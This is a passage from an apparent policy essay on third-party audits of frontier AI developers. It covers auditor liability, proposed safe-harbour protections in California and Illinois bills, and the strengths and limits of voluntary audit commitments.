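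Too much liability can also do harm. In 1931 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to make accountants pay a lender who had relied on a careless audit, because he feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". An AI catastrophe could hurt millions of people who had never heard of the auditor. If a small evaluator such as METR had to insure itself against claims from all of them, it might stop auditing and leave the work to large firms with less expertise. Other auditors might limit themselves to checks that are easy to defend in court, which encourages checklist compliance. A capped penalty for gross negligence and the power to bar an auditor would punish the worst work without driving out small evaluators.

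The Illinois Act sets no penalties for auditors, and victims can't sue under it, although other laws might help them. California's agency will be able to revoke a careless auditor's designation.

### Should a clean audit protect a company in court?

Some lawmakers have tried to reward audits with legal protection, often called a safe harbour. The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by an AI model that a state-designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May the bill offered only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A court would have assumed a certified developer had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the law as passed,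 an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

The argument for giving audited companies some legal protection is strongest where audits are voluntary. An audit costs money and may create a written record of faults that a victim's lawyer can use, so a cautious legal department might advise against having one. A promise of some protection would offset these drawbacks. It could also help a small developer get insurance, and persuade companies to be audited that would never do so just for the public good.

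Full immunity, however, removes one of the main reasons to be careful. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage that the company would have to pay for. The expected cost is $10 million a year, so a $3 million safeguard that halves the risk saves the company $5 million and is worth buying. With immunity, the safeguard saves the company nothing, so the company will buy it only if the auditor insists, and the public depends entirely on the audit for protection from such risks. Developers would also look for the most lenient certifier, since every certificate would give the same immunity.

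The presumption is less dangerous, because victims in an ordinary negligence case already have to prove that the company was careless. But it could still encourage judges to dismiss cases before victims have seen the company's internal records. California's final rule avoids this. A court can decide how much weight to give an audit based on how thorough it was, though developers get less certainty in advance.

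The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would exempt a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The developer would not need an audit. A company could therefore write a weak protocol, follow it and escape liability for ordinary carelessness.

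If lawmakers want to reward audits with protection from liability, they could limit that protection to the risks and model versions the auditor examined, and cancel it if the company withheld evidence. They could also protect companies only from punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, so that victims would still be compensated for their losses.

### The case for voluntary audits, and its limits

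The best argument for voluntary audits is speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei argued that AI can change enormously in the several years that Congress may take to act. The companies that signed the accord have 93 days from signing to hire auditors, while Illinois developers have almost 18 months between the signing of the law and the first compulsory audits. Voluntary arrangements are also easier to correct. If an access agreement works badly, METR and Anthropic can rewrite it in a week, but only the legislature can change Illinois's threshold of 10^26 operations.

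People also learn from early audits how to do later ones. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before Illinois requires one. A company may show an auditor more when a bad result carries no fine, and lawmakers can learn which evidence was useful before requiring it.

Companies keep voluntary promises unevenly. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the safety promises they had made to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half, and 11 of the 16 scored zero for protecting their model weights. The scores rest on what companies disclosed, so some may have done more than they got credit for. Outsiders had no way to tell, a problem that compulsory reports would reduce.

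Voluntary rules also fail to bind the companies that most need them. Stanton reports that Amodei warned that a single company breaking ranks could endanger the public even if most others operated safely. A careful company that delays a release after a bad audit may lose customers to a rival that was never audited, and the pressure to release anyway grows with the size of the market.

Anthropic has accepted some delays that no law required. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research that would improve later models, and it has postponed training its next model from November to January to work on security and alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the postponement. Such delays put a company in a race at a disadvantage, but Anthropic chose them and their length, and it can drop them without anyone's permission. The accord likewise lets each company's board decide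 what to do if the new auditor finds something serious, and whether to tell the public.
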